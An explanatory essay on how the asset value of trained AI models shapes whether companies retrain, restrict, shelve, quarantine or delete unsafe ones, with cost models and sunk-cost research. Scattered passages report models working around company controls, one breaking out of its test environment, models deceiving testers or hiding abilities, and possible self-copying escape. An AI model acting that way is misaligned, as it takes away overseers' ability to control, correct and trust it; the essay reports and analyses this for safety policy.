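# How the asset value of trained AI models affects decisions to delete or shelve unsafe ones

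## Weights, and what a company can do with an unsafe model

A company that trains a large AI model spends most of the money before it knows what it has made. Tests on the finished model sometimes reveal dangers, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or a tendency to work around the company's controls. The company then owns a model that cost a great deal and could earn far more, but may be unsafe to sell or even to run. Its next step depends partly on how dangerous the model is and partly on how much it is worth.

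OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its own safety rules. Slowing a release is a mild step, while permanently deleting the model is the most extreme. The options in between differ considerably in what they cost the company and how much danger they leave.

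### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Training starts with more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief who takes them gets the result of all the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing.

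Weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored as a file that is not especially large. The bigger version of VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into speech, takes up 17.6 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing such a file costs almost nothing compared with training the model or running it for customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that keeping the weights of old models is "low-cost", whereas the cost of keeping those models available to the public grows roughly in line with their number. A company that wants to save money therefore has a good reason to stop running an old model but hardly any reason to delete it.

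During training a company also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at particular points, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Later it makes backups, copies in other data centres and versions adapted to special tasks. These copies complicate deletion. If a company erases the final weights but overlooks a checkpoint from the day before, it still has practically the same model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for a secure internal register of every device and location that holds a model's weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The register is meant to prevent theft, but a company without one also could not be sure that it had deleted every copy of a model.

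### Why no one can recall published weights

Most of the leading American companies keep their best models' weights on servers they control and let customers send requests to the models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release one when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote (Gizmodo, *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer*, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

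Microsoft's experience supports Altman's point. In April 2024 its researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then withdrew it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Something similar happened with VibeVoice, which Microsoft published on 25 August 2025. Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September after finding that people were using the tool in ways it had not intended, according to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The weights of the bigger version came down the same day. Someone had uploaded a copy of them the day before, and a public collection, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, continued to offer that copy with working code that volunteers had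 restored. Microsoft's licence allows free copying, so the company had no obvious legal way to get the weights back. Neither model was dangerous on the scale that worries safety researchers, but people could have copied a more dangerous model just as easily.

Safeguards do not reliably survive the publication of a model's weights. *Beyond the binary*, a study of open-weight models by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that a model's refusals are a product of training, and that a user who holds the weights can train them away with little money or effort. Publication, like deletion, cannot be undone, so a company can decide what happens to an unsafe model only if it has kept the weights to itself.

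### Danger in use and danger in storage

Running an unsafe model can cause harm. A customer may use it to help commit a crime, or the model may do damage by its own actions while carrying out a task. A company's own staff can also create this danger in use, because they run new models for research and testing long before any release. The danger stops when everyone stops running the model.

Weights that nobody is running can also lead to harm later. A foreign intelligence service might steal them, or an employee might leak them. The company might bring the model back after a change of management or a bad year, or a new owner might do so after buying the company's assets. Most measures that make a model safer in use don't reduce these risks, because filters, monitoring and user bans operate on the company's servers, and a thief would run the model on other machines. A higher asset value makes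 the problem worse because it gives the company more reason to keep the weights and thieves more reason to steal them.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code that covers the most advanced models, companies that sign up agree to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish the weights or have them "securely deleted", so shelving a model does not end the duty. The chapter exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better one instead. The danger of storing a model therefore shrinks as public models improve, though for a newly trained frontier model this may take some time.

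### Seven responses, from repair to deletion

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the steps a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They range from blocking single users to "shutdown", which covers removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines and destroying the model. These three forms of shutdown are very different for an owner concerned with the model's value as an asset, because only destruction gives up the weights. It is more useful here to arrange the responses by how easily a company can reverse them, and to include those available before release.

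The easiest option to reverse is retraining the model or adding safeguards. Retraining here usually means a further, much cheaper round of training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Safeguards include filters on what users send and what the model returns. The company loses some time and computing power, and perhaps some customers who find the more cautious model less useful. In August 2026, Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, Axios reported. Retraining may leave the dangerous ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common method, which uses human ratings to guide training, steers a model away from dangerous output without directly removing the capability. A determined user may still draw it out. The checkpoint from before the retraining also still exists.

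Restricting access means limiting who can use the model, how much, or for what. A company can admit only customers it has vetted, cap the number of requests, or cut the model off from the internet and other tools. It loses the income from everyone it turns away and has to vet the rest. Approved customers can still cause harm with the model, as can anyone who breaks into their accounts. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, a company considers letting a few trusted customers keep using a compromised model but decides against it because of this risk.

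A company that withholds a model does not release it, or releases it only to selected users. It loses sales and possibly its lead over competitors, but it doesn't let down customers who have already built products on the model. It can also keep using the model internally to write code or help train the next one. Withholding is therefore much cheaper than it looks from outside, but the unsafe model may still be in use within the company.

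After releasing a model, a company can roll it back by replacing it with an earlier version. This harms customers as well as the company, since software built on the new model may stop working, and some customers will move to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days over invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone depended on either model by then, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once many businesses rely on a model. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If that is unclear, the company may have to withdraw several versions.

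Shelving a model means keeping its weights but no longer using it or preparing it for use, inside or outside the company. The company loses all income from the model and no longer pays to run it. It keeps the option value, which is the worth of being able to use the model later if someone finds a repair or the danger proves smaller than it seemed. The danger from using the model ends while it is shelved, but the danger from storing it remains as great as before, and may grow if people watch it less closely because it no longer earns anything.

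Quarantine adds restrictions to the weights themselves, so that very few people or systems can reach or run them. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a research model that had broken out of its test environment, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company might move the weights to isolated machines and require several people to approve any use. The extra security costs money and the restrictions slow research, but staff can still study what went wrong. The weights are harder to steal, though theft is still possible, and the managers who imposed the quarantine can usually lift it.

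Deletion destroys every copy of the model, so the company could bring it back only by retraining. The company loses the option value and the best evidence about the fault, because no one can run new tests on a deleted model. But deletion is the only one of these responses that entirely ends the danger of keeping the model in storage. O'Brien and colleagues found little guidance written specifically for decommissioning AI models.

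A company that deletes a model still knows how to make it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, with know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The company could train a similar model again, and so could a rival that hired its staff. Retraining would take money, computing power and time, whereas a thief with the weights could use the model at once.

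A company can combine these steps. It might return customers to an older model and quarantine the newer one while it looks for a repair. This is sensible, and it also lets the company indefinitely postpone deciding whether to delete the newer model.

### Four values of the same model

People who say a model is too valuable to delete may mean any of four things. Suppose a company spent $500 million training a model eight months ago, nearly all of it on computing, and has now found that the model is dangerous.

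The $500 million is a sunk cost because the company cannot recover any of it, whether it keeps or deletes the weights.

Replacement cost is what the company would pay now for an equally good model, plus the profit it would lose while waiting. This can be much lower than the original training cost. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that held here, and the price of computing had not changed, a new training run would cost about $250 million. With $100 million in profit lost during the wait, the replacement cost would be $350 million. This estimate applies only if the new model is safe. If the training method caused the danger, using it again could well produce another unsafe model, so the company would first have to find a better method.

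Expected future profit is also forward-looking, but it depends on what the existing model might earn. Suppose the model would earn $2 billion after all further costs if the company could make it safe, and nothing otherwise. If the company puts the chance of success at one in five, the expected profit is $400 million. Before the tests, the figure might have been close to $2 billion, so learning that the model is unsafe has already destroyed most of its value, whatever the company does with the weights.

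Book value is the amount recorded for the model in the company's accounts. Suppose the accountants treated most of the training bill as research and charged it against profit at the time, leaving $50 million on the books. Deleting the model would then require a $50 million write-down, which would further reduce profit without any payment being made. Shelving the model might also require a write-down.

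Shelving a model delays its expected profit, while deleting it forfeits that profit unless the company pays for a replacement. In a purely financial decision, the company should weigh these amounts, ignore the sunk cost, and give very little weight to the book value. But managers may find it hard to destroy something that cost $500 million, and lenders or investors may react badly to a write-down even when no cash has left the company. Which of these values deter companies from deleting a dangerous model, and which deter them from even shelving it?

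## What trained weights are worth and when keeping them pays

A model's training cost is a poor guide to what it will earn. Training costs still matter when a company decides whether to keep or delete a model, because it can often train a similar one, which may cost far less than the original seemed to be worth.

### What a frontier training run costs

One of the few detailed public estimates of the cost of training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, put the cost at $490 million. It estimated that the training used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time and multiplied this by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips and the price of electricity, gave the same total. But both calculations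 depend on the same estimate of chip use, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate, and xAI's public statements about chip use were vague. In an undated list of its main findings, Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run.

The uncertainty is easier to see with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and the three high ones give nearly $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since the three values are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end.

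*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own advanced AI, estimates that frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, a trend that would take single runs past $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows slower growth. The most expensive known run in the chart costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, or about a doubling each year. The database covers only some models, so it may be missing the largest runs of 2026.

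All these figures are for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before it, the company pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that never reach customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of the total at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The margins of error are wide, and OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that journalists saw before the year was over, but final runs were the smaller part of spending at all three companies.

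*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model, which also includes chips and energy. *Sovereign by necessity?* repeats these figures.

Spending has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If final training runs took the same share of this as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $400 million, spread over several models. R&D World, a trade publication, put Anthropic's total research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent. Some larger totals also include the cost of answering customers' requests. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch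 AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for the whole year.

### What survives deletion

A company that deletes a model's weights loses the output of the final training run but keeps the training data, the code and the results of its experiments, which used most of the computing budget. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The company that ran the experiments is even better placed to do so, because it has the records and the staff.

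A company that deletes an unsafe model would sometimes not have to repeat the whole final training run. Developers often train one large base model and then make several products from it by further training. For OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before answering, Epoch AI assumed that this further training used 1% to 30% as much computing as training the base model. If the dangerous behaviour arose during the further training, the company could delete the faulty version and try again from the base model quite cheaply. If it arose in the base model, every product made from that model would be suspect, and the company would have to delete them all and lose the profit from them.

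Part of a model's value can also pass into other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of a more capable one. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company needs no permission to distill its own flagship model, and can also use it to write code or produce training data for its successor. By the time the company discovers a danger, some of what made the model valuable may already be in its other products. The company then loses less by deleting the model, but deletion may also be less effective, because models trained on its output may have picked up some of the dangerous skill.

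### How fast the value falls

Models don't stay on the market long. The online essay *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* puts the median life of a released OpenAI or Anthropic model at about a year and a half, and says the companies have recently been retiring models faster. Research checkpoints that never leave the company usually go out of use even sooner. A company that shelves a new model for a year while it looks for a fix may therefore miss most of the period in which the model would have earned money.

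*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of AI performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, if an owner shelved an impressive model and brought it back a year later, customers could by then get similar results for about a thirteenth of the cost. Retraining also gets cheaper, but more slowly. At the pace of 2012 to 2023, the computing it needs falls by about two-thirds in a year.

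Rivals and the company's own cheaper products also limit what a flagship model can earn. Martindale (September 2026) reported in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models delivered 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. Some customers will pay a lot for the remaining 10%, for instance to solve hard programming problems, but many won't. Once an open-weight model is as good as the shelved one, anyone can run the open-weight model for the price of the computing, and the shelved model has hardly any commercial value left.

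Customers can react quickly to such changes. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports from the company's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic has committed to paying billions of dollars for computing while its customers are free to leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered this weak for the company and blamed it largely on Anthropic's models having become less useful relative to competitors' models.

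Fixed payments of this kind also make it more expensive to withdraw a model that is selling well. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% that quarter, but if it must pay for the computing anyway and has no other good use for it, losing a dollar of sales costs it much closer to a dollar than to 11 cents. A flagship model is therefore worth most to its owner in the months just after training, which is also when testers are most likely to find that it is dangerous.

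### A rule for keeping or deleting

Suppose a company has shelved a dangerous model and is deciding whether to keep the weights. Let p be the chance that the model becomes usable, because someone finds a repair or the danger proves smaller than it seemed. Let V be the extra profit the company would then earn from the model, compared with using the best substitute. Keeping the weights brings in pV on average.

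Keeping the weights also requires secure storage, which costs s, and carries a chance q of a disaster that deletion would have prevented, perhaps because someone steals them or because the company releases the model after a repair that did not work. The disaster would cost the company L in damages, fines and lost business. It would also do harm H to other people, not counting any harm for which the company compensates them.

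The company's expected gain from keeping the weights is therefore pV − s − qL. If deletion is free and complete, its gain from deleting them is zero. A company that cares only about its own money should delete the weights when

s + qL > pV.

For society as a whole, the harm to other people counts as well, so deletion is better when

s + q(L + H) > pV.

The original training cost is sunk, so it appears in neither formula. Replacement cost does matter, because V can never exceed it. If someone finds a repair after the company has deleted the weights, the company can train an equivalent model as one possible substitute and repair that one.

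This ceiling can be low. The company in the earlier example could replace its model for $350 million, and would need to do so only if someone found a repair. Since the chance of that is one in five, keeping the old weights saves an expected $70 million, far less than the $400 million the company expected the model to earn. The ceiling doesn't apply if the company can no longer reproduce the model, or if nobody can find a repair without studying the original weights.

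### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 30% chance of becoming usable and would then earn $1 billion more than the best substitute. Secure storage costs $20 million. Keeping the weights has a 0.5% chance of leading to a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion and other people $100 billion.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage (s) | $20 million | $20 million |
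| Expected loss from a disaster | $50 million | $550 million |
| Total expected cost of keeping | $70 million | $570 million |
| Expected profit from keeping (pV) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Better choice | Keep | Delete |

If V falls to $100 million, the expected profit is only $30 million, and the company also does better to delete the model. This is true whenever V is below about $233 million. For society, counting the harm to others, keeping the model is better only when V is above $1.9 billion. When V is between those figures, the company does better to keep a model that society would be better off deleting.

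V falls with time, so the disagreement may end even if the company's attitude doesn't change. If V fell as fast as the cost of performance in Roodman's measurements, it would drop from $1 billion to $233 million in about seven months. The company would then choose to delete the model, but society would have borne the risk of theft or misuse in the meantime.

The formula for society is rough. It understates the case for keeping the model by leaving out what users would gain beyond the price they pay, and it overstates the case by counting profit that the company merely takes from competitors as a gain.

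The company may also be able to reduce q by increasing s. Suppose spending another $60 million on storage would cut the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. This would reduce expected losses by $440 million for society but only $40 million for the company, so the company would not pay for it. With the better storage, keeping the model would cost society $190 million in expectation, well under the expected profit of $300 million, so society would be better off if the company kept the model securely than if it deleted it. In this example, the company keeps the model in cheap storage, which is worse for society than either secure storage or deletion.

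### Why the company's own loss has a limit

Shareholders in a limited company can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. If a disaster does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims or the government bear the rest. L therefore cannot be much larger than the company's value, however bad the disaster is.

Limited liability has its strongest effect on the worst disasters. Suppose the harm to other people in the example were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. The expected cost of keeping the model would rise from $570 million to about $5 billion for society, but it would stay at $70 million for the company, which would already lose everything in the $100 billion disaster.

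The size of the company matters too. If the company were worth only $200 million, a 0.5% chance of losing everything would cost it $1 million on average, and it would keep the model for almost any prospect of profit. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz, could pay for a very large accident. But if a disaster ruined its business, it would still have huge computing commitments, and its suppliers would compete with the victims for the money.

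This analysis assumes that the people in charge care only about the company's finances. Some may fear prison or disgrace, or not want to hurt anyone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as understating the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If that is right, its managers already give some weight to H, and the gap between the company's choice and society's is smaller than the formulas imply.

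### Why uncertainty favours waiting

A company may sensibly keep a shelved model for a while even if it expects to lose money on it. The economist Avinash Dixit explained the general reason in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). He considered a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. Such a firm accepts some losses before leaving, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again. For the same reason, a firm outside the market waits until the price is more than barely profitable before it enters. Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs could make firms stay in an unprofitable market for a long time.

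Deleting a model is like leaving the market, since the company would have to pay to get back in by retraining it. In another invented case, a company has a possible repair with a 30% chance of working. If the repair works, the model will earn $1 billion. If the company releases the model and the repair fails, it will lose $600 million. Releasing the model today would lose $120 million on average, so if the only alternative were deletion, the company should delete. But suppose a few months of testing would show whether the repair works. The company could then release the model only if it did and avoid the $600 million loss, which makes waiting worth $300 million before the cost of storage and the risk of a disaster. Greater uncertainty therefore makes an option more valuable, because the holder benefits from the good outcomes and can avoid the bad ones.

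Dixit's reasoning fits a dangerous model only in part. Waiting is worth less when V is falling quickly, and a repair two years later may come too late to earn anything. The firm Dixit describes also risks only its own money while it waits. A company that keeps a dangerous model holds the option, but most of the risk falls on other people, and the harm to them may be irreversible.

The risk also grows if the company keeps postponing the decision. A 0.5% chance of disaster each year comes to nearly 5% over ten years. The total could be higher, because a company is unlikely to keep paying for strong security around a model that will never earn anything.

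### The value of a dangerous specimen

A dangerous model can be worth keeping for research even if nobody will ever sell it. If it deceived its testers, researchers can use it to find out which tests would have caught the deception, look for the cause, and check whether newer models have the same fault. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom accepts that researchers need old models, for instance to measure how quickly AI is improving. But he argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model may be unacceptably reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might escape by copying itself elsewhere. A reader replied that the company could keep such a model offline in a high-security facility, where safety researchers would study it until a fixed deletion date.

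Research value, like pV, counts in favor of keeping a model. In the first worked example, the research value to society would have to exceed $270 million to justify keeping the model in its original storage. The company would count only part of that value, because much of what researchers learned would help its competitors and the public. Here the company's incentive is reversed, and it may delete a model too readily once the commercial value has gone.

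Deleting an unsafe model destroys less research value when researchers can study its fault in other ways. They can learn something from logs of what the model did, and they can sometimes reproduce the fault in a smaller, weaker model. Neither method helps much if the behaviour appears only in very capable models. Most experiments on a shelved model require running it, which brings back some of the danger that shelving had ended.

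### Who estimates p and q

The formulas are only as accurate as their inputs. A company can estimate s from its suppliers' prices and, less reliably, V from its sales. It has hardly any past cases from which to estimate p and q, because few companies have tried to repair a seriously dangerous model and no stolen model has yet caused a disaster as large as the one in the example.

A small difference in q can change whether society should keep a model. In the first worked example, society is better off deleting the model if the chance of a disaster is above roughly 0.25%. The expected cost of keeping it is $240 million at 0.2%, which is below the expected profit, and $350 million at 0.3%, which is above it. Nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event precisely enough to distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%. The company's decision is much less sensitive to q because it would keep the model at any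 chance below 2.8%.

Safety tests give only limited help. Haggstrom points out that a capable model may hide its abilities from its testers, and that people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. Both problems tend to make q look smaller than it is.

The people who supply the estimates usually have an interest in the answer. The engineers who know most about a possible repair are often the ones who built the model, and executives who own shares gain if it reaches the market. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the danger of AI considerably. Outsiders are not neutral either, since a competitor would benefit if a rival's risks were exaggerated. An independent evaluator with access to the model could estimate q better, but still not to within a tenth of a percentage point.

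A board can partly avoid the problem by calculating the thresholds before it hears anyone's estimates. Directors who know that deletion is better for society when the chance exceeds 0.25% can ask whether they are confident that it is lower, which is easier to answer honestly than a request for an exact figure. They can do the same for p, the chance that the model becomes usable. With the other numbers unchanged, society should keep the model only if p is above 57%, while keeping it pays for the company if p is above just 7%. A manager who approved a $500 million training run has a personal reason to be hopeful about repairing the model, so the money already spent, which the formulas leave out, may still influence the decision by raising the estimate of p.

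## Whether money already spent sways the decision

People who have already paid for a project tend to overrate its chances. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that could build a plane invisible to radar, although a rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. Students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average if they read that it was 90% complete, and at 34% if they read that work had not started. When other students decided whether to spend the last $1 million on the plane, 41 of 48 did so if it was nearly finished, but only 10 of 60 did if it was just a suggestion.

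If managers at an AI company overrated p by the same seven percentage points, the error would matter only in a close decision. But the people studied were students with nothing at stake, and executives might be better or worse at ignoring sunk costs.

### Experiments with students and theatre tickets

In the best-known early experiment, in 1976, Barry Staw asked business students to divide money between imaginary research projects. Students who felt responsible for an earlier choice that had failed put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded, although bad results would normally be a reason to try something else. Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people dislike admitting they have wasted money and can put off the admission by spending more.

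Arkes and Blumer also tested this with real money by giving some buyers of a $15 theatre season ticket, chosen at random, a discount of $2 or $7, which the ticket seller explained as a promotion. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. This famous experiment is fairly weak evidence, since each group had fewer than 20 people and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

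Later results are mixed. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold households a water purifier at randomly varied prices and found no consistent sign that paying more made people use it more. Other researchers have found sunk cost effects among bidders in online auctions and car owners in Singapore. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, most experiments on whether people persist with failing projects use hypothetical scenarios, and almost none test the role of personal responsibility when the consequences are real. Field data are more useful than these experiments for studying companies.

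### Acquisitions that became more expensive by chance

Sunk costs are hard to study in companies because a buyer who pays more for a business usually expects more from it, and may keep it longer for that reason. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying price changes that happened by chance after the buyer had signed the contract.

American companies often buy other businesses with their own shares, and many contracts fix the number of shares rather than their dollar value. Suppose a company agrees to pay a million shares worth $100 each. If a general rise in the stock market lifts the share price to $108 before the deal closes, the purchase costs $108 million instead of $100 million. The buyer has no less cash and has learned nothing new about the business. Guenzel compared such deals made in the same year, using only the part of each price change that came from the market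 as a whole.

In a simple model, a business is worth Z to other owners and Z + X to its present owner, where X is negative if the two companies fit together badly. A sensible manager ignores sunk costs and sells whenever X is below zero. A manager who dislikes writing off money sells only when X is below −κC, where C is the whole purchase price and κ measures the strength of the dislike. If κ were 0.05, this manager would put up with a loss of up to $5 million on the $100 million purchase, or $5.4 million if the price had risen to $108 million. A chance increase in the price should therefore make later sales rarer if sunk costs sway managers, and make no difference if they don't.

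Buyers were less likely to sell an acquisition later if chance had raised its cost. Guenzel found 279 share-based acquisitions that the buyers later sold off completely, and matched each to a similar acquisition that the buyer had not sold. The typical deal was worth about $99 million. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of chance cost increases, a difference of 1.28% of the buyer's stock-market value, cut the rate of later sales by 8% to 9%.

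Market movements did not predict later sales when they came just after a deal had closed, too late to change the price, or before closing when the contract fixed the price in dollars. This suggests that other movements affected sales through the price paid. Guenzel also found that the effect was stronger while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge. The same cost increase reduced the rate of sales by 13% under that chief executive and by 7% under a successor, though the 7% could be due to chance.

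The effect is real but not large. Guenzel estimates that buyers whose costs had risen sold an average of 87 days later than they otherwise would have, with a median delay of 38 days. Their shares did 3.9% worse than their industry over this period, although the poor performance may have prompted the sale rather than the reverse. Selling an ordinary business that no longer fits one to three months late is a modest mistake. A similar delay could be more serious for a dangerous model, which someone could steal or misuse in the meantime.

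### Drug trials that ran late

Training a model is more like developing a drug than buying a company. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 drug projects. For many of them, the developer had registered an expected completion date before the trial began. Trials finished nearly a year late on average, and delays cost money because the company has to keep paying staff and caring for patients. Companies dropped 31% of projects after a completed trial, but a delay one standard deviation longer made them 4.4 percentage points (roughly 15%) less likely to do so.

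To test whether the effect arose only because companies take more time over promising drugs, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by other trials crowding the same sites, which made patients and staff harder to find. These delays had a similar effect, even when the crowding came from trials for unrelated diseases. Delays also had no significant relation to outside estimates of the drug's chance of approval or to its expected sales. Companies that stuck with late projects started fewer new ones.

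As with the acquisitions, the effect depended on the chief executive. It was about twice as large when the chief executive at the start of the trial was still in the job at the end. It was also larger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price.

The study is a limited guide to unsafe models because Guenzel and Liu included only trials that had met their goals. They measured how companies treat a late project with decent results, but a model that fails its safety tests is more like a drug that has harmed patients in a trial. Managers may find it easier to abandon a project when the bad news is that clear, or they may explain it away.

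### Small drug firms with nothing else to sell

A manager can persist with a bad project without caring about past spending. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared what large and small companies did with 235 cancer drugs after starting the first phase of human trials. The small companies had little revenue and usually only one or two drugs in development.

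Guedj and Scharfstein model the decision to start a drug's next trial with two formulas, neither of which includes past spending. In the first, a company should start the trial if pX − I ≥ A, where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the payoff if it does, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Without the drug, a small firm may close or have to start again in a field where its manager's expertise is worth less. If avoiding this is worth b to the manager, the firm continues whenever pX − I + b ≥ A. Managers of large companies have less reason to favour any one drug, since they can put the money into another.

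The small firms did continue more often, especially those with more than $30 million in cash.

| | Large firms | Small firms, little cash | Small firms, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs studied | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Went on to phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, went on to phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Of the 31 drugs the cash-rich small firms took into phase II, only one reached phase III in time. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in these firms' phase II trials, compared with 12% in the large companies' trials. It looks as though managers spent money on drugs they should have dropped. The firms with less cash would have had to ask outside investors to pay for the next trial, and those investors could have refused.

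Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that the small firms were instead taking sensible gambles on drugs with bigger payoffs. The small firms' drugs were not significantly more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, although large companies' sales forces may explain part of that difference. However, the amount of cash each firm had was not random. Some firms may have had more because investors were unusually hopeful about the drug, and the managers may have shared that hope. Guedj and Scharfstein allow for this by letting b stand for excessive optimism as well as self-interest.

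### When quitting damages a manager's reputation

Managers may also persist with a failing project to protect their reputations, an explanation that Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut developed in 1989. Suppose a manager chooses a project and later learns privately that it is going badly. The board cannot see this, but it can see whether the manager abandons the project. If the manager does, the board may conclude that the manager chose badly, and the manager could lose pay or a future job. Continuing is rational for the manager if this personal loss is greater than the manager's share of what the company loses by continuing.

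That share is often small. In the earlier example of a shelved model, if V was $100 million, the company lost an expected $40 million by keeping the weights. A manager who owned 1% of the company would bear $400,000 of that loss. Many executives would pay that much to avoid looking incompetent.

The explanation depends on the manager knowing more than everyone else. If the board has already seen the bad news, abandoning the project reveals nothing. In laboratory experiments reported in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) found that this gap in knowledge played a key role in whether people persisted. They point out that a company can change the gap through its organisation and the way it rewards people.

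Banks have a version of the same problem, since a manager can hide a bad loan by extending it. Halac and Kremer found in *Experimenting with Career Concerns* that when managers learn about a project through bad news, such as a default, the distortion tends to be worse for projects with higher expected quality. Safety tests also deliver bad news, so if the result carries over, managers would be slowest to give up the models that had seemed most promising.

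Concern for reputation could also encourage managers at an AI company to shelve a model. Unlike a failed drug, a model that is too dangerous to release may impress investors because it is so capable, so announcing that the company has shelved it could improve the managers' standing. This is less likely if the model is unsafe because it ignores instructions, which suggests that the company trained it poorly.

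### Telling the explanations apart

According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, sticking with a failing project is not necessarily irrational, and one has to ask why someone did it. The reason is particularly hard to identify with AI models because those that cost the most to train are usually also the most expensive to replace, so a company that keeps its costliest model may be making a sound decision. Looking at events that change only one motive can help separate the three explanations.

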